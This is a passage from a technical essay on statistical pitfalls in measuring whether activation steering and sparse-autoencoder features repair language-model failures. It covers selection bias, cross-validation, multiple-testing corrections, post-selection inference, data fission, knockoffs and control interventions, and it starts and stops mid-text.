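apart. With 4,096 directions and 50 cases per group, the gap is 12.8 standard deviations, an apparently perfect separation. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, but even 100 of them would give a gap of 2. On new cases the gap is zero.

Leakage can also be cruder. If option B is the right answer to most of the collected failures, a vector built from those questions may simply push the model towards B, which would fix many of the failures without improving the model's reasoning.

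Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran an analysis both with and without this kind of overlap. The study used Llama-3.1-8B and MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model answered each training question ten times. Liu labelled a long wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers to that question were right, and sorted most of the other wrong answers into factual errors and broken reasoning. A classifier identified which of the three kinds an answer was from the activations 51.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

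Liu then computed one direction for each kind of failure and removed all three from the activations. The classifier's accuracy fell to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect. The drop came from overfitting, so it is not strong evidence that the three directions carry the information. When Liu computed the directions on one part of the data and removed them from another, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points. The comparison with random directions could not detect this, because random directions are not fitted to the data. The 25.8% was also a clue because it is below chance, and a classifier that has lost its information should fall only to chance.

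That analysis measured only what a classifier could read. To test the model's answers, Liu built steering vectors from training questions and applied them to 1,273 separate test questions, using 29 combinations of method, layer and strength. In 21 combinations, accuracy changed by less than 2 points in either direction. The other eight lowered it by 2.6 to 12.1 points.

The best of the 29 settings gained 1.8 points. The standard error of each change was about 1.3 points, so the best of 29 independent settings with no effect would be expected to gain more than that by chance, about 2.7 points.

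Someone who looked only at the failures could have drawn a very different conclusion from the same runs. In the 15 settings for which Liu lists corrections, steering corrected between 28% and 38% of the questions the unsteered model had missed. The setting with the highest correction rate changed overall accuracy by 0.9 points, while the setting that lowered it by 12.1 points still corrected 28% of the missed questions.

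Liu also trained a small network to adjust the activations, which raised accuracy by 2.8 points (p = 0.025). Liu treats this as a separate hypothesis that needs no correction for the earlier trials. A stricter reader would count it as the thirtieth attempt on the same test questions and require a p-value below about 0.002. Testing the trained network on new questions would be more informative than deciding whether to apply the correction.

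Scores can also drop on new data for reasons other than selection. In another part of the study, Liu trained a probe at each of 32 layers to tell right answers from wrong ones and kept the best layer. The chosen probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one 71.6% of the time on the data used to choose it, but only 61.0% on the test questions. With a standard error of about 0.8 points, picking the best of 32 layers explains at most about 2 of the 10.6 points lost. Liu attributes most of the loss to a change in temperature from 0.8 to 0.1.

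### Splitting the cases three ways

The cleanest remedy uses different questions for each job.

1. Divide the questions at random into a construction set, a tuning set and a test set. Keep all answers to a question, and all rewordings of it, in the same set.
2. Build the steering vector from the construction set.
3. Try the layers and strengths on failures from the tuning set and choose one setting.
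4. Collect the failures in the test set and measure the chosen setting's net gain on them against a rerun arm.

In the inert example, the winning setting might show 48% on the tuning set, but it would return to 38% on the test set and the net gain would be about zero.

*When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) followed this design to steer a model that reviews scientific papers. It built the vector from 5,000 papers, chose the layer and strength on 100 others, and reported results on a third set. It compared six choices of layers at one strength, then eight strengths at the best of those choices, for a total of 14 runs instead of the 48 in a full grid. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) used 50 questions per behaviour to choose settings and another 50 to test them.

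Tuning and test data can still overlap slightly after a split. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with users, chose its intervention strengths on separate questions because tuning on the test data would inflate the results. It also kept both orderings of a question on the same side of the split. But because it repeated the procedure with several random seeds, 12% to 15% of the final test questions were still used for tuning.

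When a study compares methods, each method needs its own search for a layer and strength, and the searches should be about the same size. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chose the layers for all its methods on training transcripts, but used a vector from only one method to do so. The paper acknowledges that this mildly favours that method. Testing on held-out cases would not remove such an advantage, because the chosen layers would suit that method better on new cases too.

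### Nested cross-validation and cross-fitting

A three-way split leaves only a fraction of the failures for the test. Cross-validation instead divides the cases into parts and tests on each part in turn, so every case is used for testing. This avoids inflating the result only if every choice is made again in each round, without using the part being tested.

Varma and Simon measured the bias that comes from using the same cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings and to estimate its error. They generated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 40 samples and 6,000 random features unrelated to the labels. On each one, they tuned a classifier and recorded the cross-validation error of the best setting. This error averaged 37.8%, although the classifier's true error was 50%. In 22% of the data sets, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points below the true error.

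Nested cross-validation places the tuning inside a second loop. For the 230 failures in the example, it would work as follows.

1. Divide the failures into five parts of 46, keeping answers to the same question together.
2. Set one part aside. Use only the other 184 failures to build the vector and choose among the 25 settings, with an inner round of cross-validation so that no case helps to build the vector that is tried on it.
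3. Apply the chosen setting to the 46 failures set aside and record the results.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the five results.

Varma and Simon obtained an average error of 54.2% this way on their random data, slightly above the true 50%. They attribute the difference to the slightly smaller training sets inside the loop. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to the statistician Stone, who argued that choosing a model and assessing it call for different forms of cross-validation.

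The five rounds may choose different settings, so the average describes the whole procedure of building and tuning, not one layer and strength. The procedure takes many runs because the vector changes each time. With 25 settings, the example needs about 23,000 steered runs, compared with 5,750 for one sweep over all 230 failures.

Cross-fitting takes less compute when the vector comes from other data and stays fixed. Researchers run every setting on every failure once and divide the failures into two halves. They choose the best setting on one half and measure its success rate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two rates. For 50 failures and 25 settings, this needs only the 1,250 runs already in the sweep. Berman and colleagues point out that any such split leaves fewer cases to choose from, which makes it easier to miss the best setting, and that a corrected estimate can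 be too uncertain to reveal a real improvement.

### Publishing the whole strength curve

Researchers can also show the result at every strength they tried. If the vector had no effect, the curve would fluctuate around 38%, with a point near 48% at an arbitrary strength. A smooth rise followed by a fall at high strengths, where the model starts to break down, is much less likely to occur by chance.

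*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and summarizes the whole curve in one steerability score. This range is also useful for a repair study. Strength zero is the model without steering, so fresh runs at zero serve as a rerun arm. Negative strengths push the other way, so they should not repair the same failures equally well.

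A plot of accuracy against strength can still hide a search over layers. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) tests 18 layers and strengths from 0.25 to 32, and plots the best accuracy over all layers at each strength. These are tuning curves, and the paper labels them as validation results. If a repair study plotted its test results this way, an inert vector measured on 50 failures would appear to repair about 48% of them at every strength. Plotting one curve per layer avoids the problem.

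### A gain that survived

Selecting the best settings does not always create the effect. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) asked which activations make the best steering vectors. They tried to make three models show 20 behaviours, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. They were inducing behaviours rather than repairing errors, but the search over settings was of the same kind.

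One paper compared several sources for the steering vector, including the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour and the average over an answer that already shows it. For each source, it searched over the layer to read from, the layer to steer and the strength, and reported the best score. Steering succeeded 47.6% of the time on average with the prompt source and 19.8% with the answer source. The paper cautions that these best scores may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

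Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison with five random splits, choosing all three settings on validation questions and measuring success on other questions. The table gives the prompt source's advantage over the answer source in percentage points.

| Model | Best scores over the grid | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21.7 | 19.8 |
| Qwen | 31.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma | 30.5 | 28.1 |

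The advantage shrank by less than a tenth. A third source, which added worked examples to the prompt, still had held-out advantages of 25.3 to 41.4 points. The differences between sources were large to begin with, and much of the upward bias cancelled because both sides of each comparison used the same search. The bias would not cancel this way in a repair study that compares a tuned intervention with an untuned baseline.

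### Wear on a reused test set

A test set stops being held out when its results influence the next choice. Suppose a team tests its chosen setting, is disappointed, changes the layer and tests again. After ten rounds with an inert vector on 50 test failures, the best result would be about 46%, the same as if the team had tuned on those cases from the start.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed that reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy even when the set is large. The paper simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label assigned by coin flip. An analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then built a classifier from 500 of them. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed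 50%.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the held-out data only through a program. The analyst submits a measurement, and the program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the difference is within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two averages are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with a little noise added. After a fixed number of these disagreements, the program stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

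The method suits large data sets better than collections of failures. Its guarantee requires a number of held-out cases proportional to ln(m/β)/τ², where m is the number of measurements, τ the error allowed and β the accepted risk of exceeding it. For 25 measurements, an error of 5 percentage points and a risk of 5%, this expression is about 2,500, and a constant and the budget increase the requirement further. In a small repair study, it is better to use the test set only once, after committing to every choice in writing.

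### When there are too few failures to split

A strong model may fail only 50 questions in a test, so splitting the failures three ways leaves very few in each set. This is a fair objection to the three-way split, but it doesn't justify tuning and measuring on the same runs.

The construction and tuning sets need not come from the same test. Fang and colleagues chose their features and strengths on older competition problems. Researchers can also make some choices without looking at repairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* ranks layers by how well the two sets of training examples separate at each layer. Steering at the top-ranked layer took five runs and recovered a median of 83% of the improvement found by the full sweep of 110 runs. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97%.

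*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that the choice of strength "remains largely heuristic" and suggests first finding the largest strength at which the model still writes normally. Researchers can do this on ordinary prompts, which leaves fewer strengths to compare on the scarce failures.

Another option is to split the runs instead of the failures, as Liao and Liang did with their agents. This removes the luck of sampling, so a vector with no effect would fall back to 38%. But the setting may still be fitted to those particular questions, so the result supports a claim about these 50 failures, and a claim about the model's failures in general would require testing on new failures.

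Statistical corrections can use all the cases at once. One of those that Berman and colleagues tested pulls each setting's rate towards the average of all settings, keeping a fraction

α = (true variance between settings) / (true variance between settings + standard error²)

of its distance from that average. If the 25 measured rates vary no more than chance predicts, the estimated true variance is zero and the winner's 48% falls back to 38%. If their variance is twice what chance predicts, the winner keeps half its lead. The estimate becomes unreliable with few settings, and it can undervalue one setting that is much better than the rest.

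Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction that gives a valid confidence interval for the best-scoring setting. It works however strongly the candidates depend on one another, so it suits neighbouring layers and strengths tested on the same questions. It requires a record of every setting tried, including those abandoned early. It cannot correct for leakage through the direction, because a vector built from the test failures biases the results at every layer and strength.

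## Picking features after seeing the results

Trying 25 settings made an inert steering vector look 10 points better than it was. Searches over SAE features can be far larger. The autoencoders of Fang and colleagues had 65,536 features, and a researcher might try steering with hundreds or thousands of them to find the one that repairs the most failures.

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 inert features on 50 of the failures in the running example. Each feature's true repair rate is 38%, the same as an unchanged rerun, and each measured rate has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws lies on average 3.24 standard errors above the mean, so the best feature will appear to repair about 55% of the failures. With all 65,536 features, the best would appear to repair about 60%. By chance alone, about 50 of the 1,000 would beat the rerun rate at the 5% significance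 level.

The labels on SAE features make these chance results more convincing. If the best of the 1,000 features responds to units of measurement, a reader can easily imagine why it would help with physics problems, but could have found an equally good reason for a feature that responds to negation or to the word "therefore".

### The dead salmon and circular analysis

Brain-imaging researchers encountered this problem earlier. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that an analysis of a kind common at the time found voxels, small cubes of the brain image, that significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 voxels contain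 only noise, about 500 will appear significant at the 5% level.

Vul and colleagues showed in the same year that a related practice inflates correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Suppose researchers scan 16 people, compare 10,000 voxels of pure noise with a personality score, and keep the voxels with p below 0.001. About ten will pass, each with a positive or negative correlation of at least 0.74 in size, because a weaker correlation can't reach that threshold with only 16 people. If the researchers then report the average size of the correlations in those voxels, it will be high only because of how they selected the voxels.

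*The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion piece, reports that Vul noticed implausible results, such as high correlations between brain activity and how fast people walked out of the scanner room. The piece dismisses the dead fish but describes the lack of independence as a serious problem. It also says statisticians had long known about such problems.

Neuroscientists often credit Kriegeskorte and colleagues, also in 2009, with describing the general error, circular analysis or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example with neurons. A treatment does not change the average firing rate, so the researchers group the neurons by how much they fired before it. The least active neurons then seem to respond by firing more, and the most active by firing less. Regression to the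 mean would produce this pattern without any treatment, just as it makes failed questions succeed on a rerun.

Correcting for multiple tests guards against false positives like those in the salmon study, but it doesn't fix a circular estimate. If a voxel's true correlation with behaviour is 0.3 but luck raises the measured value to 0.8, that inflated value can pass a strict test and go into the paper.

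Choosing what to study by one measure can also hide results on another. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a study of memory, avoided double dipping by analysing connections across the whole brain instead of only among the most active regions. The most active regions were almost absent from the networks it found.

Circular analysis rarely requires bad intentions. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. It commends one early study in which the researchers openly stated that they chose the time windows after inspecting the data. Someone who spends weeks browsing SAE features and trying out the promising ones can lose track in the same way.

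Researchers may also ignore how many analyses they ran. *Neuroplasticity in Post-Stroke Aphasia* reviewed 86 imaging studies of how language processing reorganises after a stroke. The studies reported between 1 and 64 analyses each, and none corrected for running several. With 64 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 96%.

### Correcting for the number of features

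The Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for every feature. If researchers test m features and accept an error rate of α, they count a feature as significant only when its p-value is below α/m. The p-value is the probability that an inert feature would score at least as high. For 1,000 features and an α of 5%, the cutoff is 0.00005, and a feature has to repair at least 58% of the 50 failures to pass. The top-scoring inert feature, which repaired 55%, fails because its p-value is 0.0006.

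The Bonferroni correction keeps the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false discovery, at or below α, whether or not the tests depend on each other. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer features. It sorts the p-values of the m features from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. With 1,000 features and α = 0.05, the advantage is tiny, since ten discoveries relax the cutoff only from 0.0000500 to 0.0000505.

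Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a looser standard in 1995. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries among the features reported. It also sorts the p-values, then finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i·q/m

and reports the first i features, where q is the share of false discoveries that the researchers will accept on average. The guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

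Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 features raise the repair rate from 38% to 58%, while the other 980 have no effect. The table compares the methods' approximate expected results, treating the 38% as known from many reruns. In the last row, the researchers use 25 failures to shortlist features with p below 0.01, then test the shortlist on the other 25 failures with a Bonferroni correction for the shortlisted features only.

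| Method | Measured repair rate needed | Working features found | Inert features reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 47% | 20 | 49 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 10% | 53% | 16 | 2 |
| Bonferroni or Holm, 5% level | 58% | 10 | 0.05 |
| Split failures, then Bonferroni | 59% on the second half | 6 | 0.02 |

Without a correction, most of the reported features are inert. A Bonferroni correction removes nearly all of the inert features but also misses half of the working ones, so it lowers power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Splitting the data lowers power even more in this example. But it lets researchers make the shortlist by any method, including reading labels and transcripts, and still get an unbiased estimate for each shortlisted feature from the second half.

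The corrections applied to all 50 failures do not give an unbiased estimate of the repair rate. Because of the winner's curse, the working features that pass Bonferroni show an average repair rate of about 62%, four points above the true rate. Researchers therefore need fresh runs to measure the size of an effect, even after a strict test has shown that it exists.

The number m must include every feature the researchers tried on these failures, even those they quickly gave up on, but it can leave out features they ruled out without looking at repairs. A researcher who first ruled out more than 99% of the candidates based on the words each feature promotes, as Fang and colleagues did, would have to correct for at most about 650 tests instead of 65,536.

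### Conditioning on the selection

Another approach is to measure how surprising a result is, given that researchers would have reported it only if it was large. Suppose a team reports a feature only when its repair rate is more than 2 standard errors above the rerun rate (z > 2). In the running example, the feature must repair more than 48% of the failures. One feature passes by repairing 51%, which gives z = 2.5.

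The ordinary one-sided p-value is the chance that an inert feature has a z-score above 2.5, which is 0.006. But readers would never have heard of this feature if its score had been below 2. The relevant comparison is with other inert features that also passed 2:

p = P(Z > 2.5) / P(Z > 2) = 0.0062 / 0.0228 = 0.27

More than a quarter of the inert features the team mentions would look at least this good. A feature needs a z-score of about 3.05, or a repair rate of 54%, to reach p = 0.05 after conditioning on the team mentioning it.

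In *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) built a general theory on this idea. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many effects and test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. The usual two-sided cutoff of 1.96 then gives false positives for 16% of the null effects tested, instead of 5%. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%.

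*A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) explains that the ordinary test still controls errors overall, because most true nulls are never tested. But it doesn't control errors among the tests that researchers run, and those are the results readers see.

The conditional test limits the chance of a false positive for each selected feature, but not the chance of at least one false positive across the whole list (the familywise error rate). Of 1,000 inert features, about 23 would exceed z = 2 by chance, and about one of those would also pass the conditional test at the 5% level. Fithian and colleagues show how to control the familywise error rate as well, by dividing α by the number of features selected and also conditioning on that number.

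The paper also explains why familywise control alone can mislead. Suppose a study asks about red meat and heart disease 90% of the time and about statins otherwise, depending on the data. If its error rate is 2% for red meat and 30% for statins, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%. The study meets the 5% standard, but a reader who cares about statins faces a 30% error rate. The paper considers the false discovery rate a better match to what researchers want when they have a large group of interchangeable candidates awaiting follow-up. That describes an early screen of SAE features, but not a paper that names one feature as the cause of a failure.

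#### The truncated normal distribution

If a score follows a bell curve and researchers see it only when it is above 2, the scores they see follow a truncated normal distribution, which is the same curve with everything below 2 cut off. The p-value is the share of the remaining area that lies beyond the observed score.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, showed that the same curve applies to a more complicated selection. The lasso is a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so chooses variables. They prove that the lasso chooses a particular set of variables, with particular signs, exactly when the data satisfy a list of linear inequalities. With the rest of the data held fixed, these inequalities limit the estimate to an interval. The estimate follows a normal curve truncated to that interval, which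 gives exact p-values and confidence intervals when the noise is normal with known variance.

When researchers report only the best of many independent features, the lower limit of the interval is the second-best feature's score, because the best feature had to exceed it to be reported. Suppose the best feature repairs 55% of the failures (z = 3.24) and the second-best repairs 53% (z = 2.95). The p-value is P(Z > 3.24) / P(Z > 2.95), or about 0.38. On this test, such a narrow lead is weak evidence, though a much larger one would give a small p-value.

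Judging the top feature against the runner-up can be too strict when several features work, because two strong features with similar scores make each other look unremarkable. Fithian and colleagues give an example with scores of 2.9 and 2.5. Holding the runner-up at 2.5 gives the winner a two-sided p-value of 0.30. If the analyst instead assumes that the runner-up has no real effect, the p-value is 0.007, but that result is reliable only if the assumption is correct.

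Repair results are counts of successes, so a normal curve only roughly approximates them when there are 50 cases. Fithian and colleagues describe an exact test for a clinical trial that compares several drugs with a placebo and then tests the best ones. It is Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two success rates, restricted to the outcomes in which the drug would have been selected. A repair study could treat features as the drugs and the rerun arm as the placebo, but it would have to allow for using the same failures in every arm.

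### Using the same data for choosing and testing

Data splitting leaves the first half of the data out of the test, even if it still holds useful information after selection. Fithian and colleagues recover some of that information with a method they call data carving, which selects on one part of the data, then tests on the other part plus any information in the first part that the selection did not use. They compared the two methods in simulations with 100 observations and 200 variables, seven of which had real effects.

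| Observations used to select | Chance of selecting all seven | Power with splitting | Power with carving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 93% | 99% |
| 75 | 68% | 47% | 97% |
| 100 | 99% | none left to test | 80% |

Power here is the chance of confirming a real variable once all seven real variables have been selected. Using more data for selection improves the choice of variables but leaves too little data for the test under splitting, while carving loses much less power. Holding back only two observations from selection raised carving's power from 80% to 91%, and the researchers could not explain why.

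Carving and other conditional methods require an explicit selection rule, such as "the three features with the highest scores", whose effect researchers can calculate or simulate. Choosing "the features that scored well and whose labels made sense to us" doesn't follow such a rule, so only a method that separates the data beforehand will work.

Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data fission*, offer a way to do so without dividing the cases. Take a measured score X with a normal error of known variance. Draw random noise Z with the same variance and compute

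f = X + τZ and g = X − Z/τ

where τ is a positive number that the researchers choose. The noise enters the two scores with opposite signs, in amounts that exactly cancel their correlation, so f and g are independent although both come from X. Researchers can use f to pick a feature by any method and g to test it. With τ = 1, each score has twice the variance of X, the same as if half the cases had gone to each task.

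Fission therefore has no more power than random splitting in this simple setting, but it uses every failure both to pick features and to test them. That helps when a kind of error is rare. If only three of the 50 failures involve it, a random split could put all three on one side.

The method requires knowing how noisy the scores are. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) notes that both fission and a related method, data thinning, need a known scale parameter for normal data. If the assumed variance is wrong, f and g are correlated and some of the selection bias returns. A repair study can estimate the variance from repeated runs. If scores for different features are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations.

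*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) proves that no function can thin a single right-or-wrong answer into independent, informative parts. Leiner and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They flip each result with a known probability, use the resulting version to select features, and work out the distribution of the true result given that version. Thinning can divide a count of successes over several runs, since *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) covers families in which independent counts add up to another count of the same kind. For repair studies, this is equivalent to randomly splitting the runs into two groups, as Liao and Liang did.

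### Testing the search on a network that learned nothing

The corrections so far compare a feature with chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is often the wrong comparison, because a neural network with random weights can also produce results well above chance.

The paper's simplest demonstration uses BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. Several patterns passed an uncorrected 5% significance test. A linear probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing, although the network had never been trained. According to the paper, a standard correction should remove the individual correlations, but the probe is a harder case because its accuracy is truly above chance.

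The proposed test repeats the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network. If T is the score for the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised copies scoring at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applied the test with 100 copies to three well-known kinds of finding. For film-review sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. For the locations of places, probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model, already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates from the place names' embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Passing these through randomised layers lowered the figure to about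 38%. The final trained layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, so the trained layers had added something beyond the embeddings.

A probe can find sentiment in the randomised copies because words such as "awful" carry it by themselves, and enough of it survives the random layers. These results therefore do not mean that the trained model ignores sentiment or grammar. The randomised copies show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the input, and training may explain the rest.

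Researchers can use a network with random weights to test the earlier claim that a feature or direction reflects something the model learned, but they can't measure repairs on it because it cannot solve maths problems. For the repair search, plain reruns can serve as the baseline instead. Researchers could rerun each of the 50 failures 20 times, then score a fake feature by randomly drawing one stored run for each failure. Scoring 1,000 fake features and keeping the highest score imitates a search through features that have no effect. Repeating that whole process shows how high luck alone tends to push the winning score, which would average about 55% in the running example. This takes 1,000 actual runs, compared with 50,000 for the search it checks.

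The same paper identifies four ways interpretability findings fail, three of which are estimation error, misspecification, and a mismatch between the measurement and the claim. Estimation error includes unstable results and missing corrections, as when researchers pick the best of 1,000 inert features. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This would happen if researchers searched for a single responsible feature when the failure depended on hundreds. A mismatch occurs when, for example, researchers report an apparent repair rate as if it were a net gain.

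The paper considers the remaining one, non-identifiability, the most fundamental. It occurs when several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In the paper's example, two units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit changes nothing because the other does the same job. An analyst who keeps only A can reproduce the output perfectly and conclude that A is the mechanism, while one who keeps only B can conclude that B is. Setting each unit to 1 by itself shows that both matter. Similarly, two features in a repair study might each correct the same mistake, and the search would select whichever happened to score higher. The repair would be real, but it would not show that the selected feature explains the mistake.

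### Knockoffs for SAE features

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried to control false discoveries with model-X knockoffs. This method creates a fake copy of every feature. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but researchers generate them without looking at the outcome, so they carry no extra information about it. A regression then predicts the outcome from the originals and copies together, and each feature gets the score

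W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of its copy|

For a feature with no link to the outcome, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t is therefore a good estimate of how many useless ones have W above t. The method picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

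Enkhbayar used a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and an autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer. The task was to classify 4,096 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features, and 129 passed at q = 10% with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158.

The test does not support the paper's claims that at most 10% of the 129 selected features are false positives and that the other 75% of the features tested are noise or spurious. The false discovery rate is an average over many repetitions, so any one list may contain more than 10% false positives, and a feature that fails the test may just have a signal too weak to detect. The guarantee also assumes that the copies imitate the original features correctly. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a poor description of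 features that are often zero, as SAE features are. One of the top ten was active on only 5% of the inputs.

Because the numerator of the fraction is at least 1, knockoffs with q = 10% must also report either at least ten features or none. Researchers can therefore use the method to screen a dictionary for candidates, but not to confirm a single feature.

### Features that pass the test and repair nothing

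Enkhbayar's test can show that a feature's activation helps predict the label, but not that changing the feature would improve the model's answers. In one of the medical studies examined later, intervening on 3,695 statistically significant features changed nothing.

A feature can correlate with failures without causing them if it only reflects the model's uncertainty. It may also hold relevant information that later layers don't use, or duplicate another pathway that still works after an intervention changes the feature. More data will make the correlation more certain, but it won't make the feature more useful for fixing the failures.

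Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested four existing statistical methods for choosing which features to steer with. Each method ranks features by how much they differ between examples with and without a wanted behaviour, then steers with the top k. As k rose from 100 to 1,500, steering success in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so the lower-ranked features added little or did harm.

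The team also built 32 feature sets by keeping the top 50 features and drawing the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of these sets beat the original top 100. The team takes this as direct evidence that better combinations exist, but chance could explain it. If ranks 51 to 150 were all equally useful, about half the random sets would beat the original by luck, and the best of the 32 would look about two standard errors better than it was. The experiment does suggest that the exact ranking matters little in that range. To show that a particular set is better, the team would have to test it again on new prompts.

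The rankings miss useful features partly because autoencoders often split a concept among several similar features, and only some of these score highly. Adding features that point in nearly the same direction as the top ones improved the average success rate in all 24 comparisons of model, task and ranking method, although many of the gains were under 2 percentage points.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) first tested for association by picking the 300 features whose activity differed most between safety-related prompts and neutral text. They then tested for causal influence, keeping only the features that measurably shifted the model's output probabilities. Finally, they steered with each remaining feature at up to eight strengths and checked whether the model's refusal rate on 100 prompts rose by at least 10 percentage points.

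The share of features that never reached this level varied widely. It was zero of 300 at both layers tested in a Llama model, 12 of 100 at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 46 of 100 at a late layer of the larger Gemma-2-9B. A feature can therefore change the model's probabilities without changing its behaviour enough to matter. The true number of failures is probably lower, because some of the 46 might have worked at higher strengths and the keyword search caught only 57.5% of refusals. Refusing a request is a simpler change than correcting a wrong answer.

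Khan and colleagues found that features with close neighbours in the dictionary usually needed less steering strength. Adding a feature's direction also moves the activations along every feature that points partly the same way, so the neighbours may help produce the refusal. Even when steering succeeds, the named feature may be responsible for only part of the effect.

### Searching in order to find hypotheses

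Open-ended searching is reasonable, since nobody could have guessed in advance which of 65,536 features might matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work generates hypotheses instead of testing them. The problem arises when the number used to pick out a feature is also reported as the measure of its effect.

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) is an example of useful exploration. The team studied MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports, using an autoencoder with 16,384 features. A language model described each feature from 50 examples, and the team scored the description by how well it predicted the feature's activity on 200 others. They published the scores for nearly all the features, including the 46%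 that scored below 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75.

The team then steered with a set of highly interpretable features, which should work better than a random sample. Even with the most successful feature, only 11.3% of the 7,906 reports changed in the intended way and no other. Across all the features, about 35% of reports did not change at all, and unintended changes were more common than intended ones. For example, steering with a feature for telephone notifications added a collapsed lung and a second pleural effusion to one report.

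The 11.3% is also the highest-scoring feature's result, but luck can't have added much to it. With 7,906 reports, its standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, so picking the highest of several dozen features would inflate it by less than one point.

Among the 50 most interpretable features examined in the exploration, those that were active more often tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.40. Other researchers could test this by predicting the same relationship for a new set of features before steering with any of them.

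Features with large intended effects when the team added them also had large effects when it subtracted them, with a correlation of 0.90 across 67 features. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the features act roughly linearly, even far below their normal range. Another possible explanation is that some directions disturb the relevant part of the report whether they are added or subtracted. A new experiment could distinguish between these explanations by checking whether adding a feature makes its concept appear and subtracting it makes the concept disappear.

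## Choosing a control intervention

Rerunning the failed cases without the intervention shows how many would have succeeded anyway, but it can't show whether the other fixes depended on the specific direction or whether any disturbance of the activations would have worked as well.

Suppose the 1,000 questions in the running example are multiple-choice with four options, and researchers keep the 67 that the model gets wrong in all eight runs. Rerun without any intervention, the model gets 6% of these right. If a vector wrecked the model's reasoning and left it picking options at random, the model would get 25% right, a net gain of 19 percentage points. Random guessing easily improves the score on consistent failures because the model's usual answers to them are right less often than guesses.

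To rule this out, researchers need a control intervention, which disturbs the model in a comparable way but lacks the property they think matters. Of the six controls in the table, the first four are progressively stricter, and the last two test separate claims about sign and place.

| Control | What it shares with the real intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal length | Layer and length | Would any push of this length do as much? |
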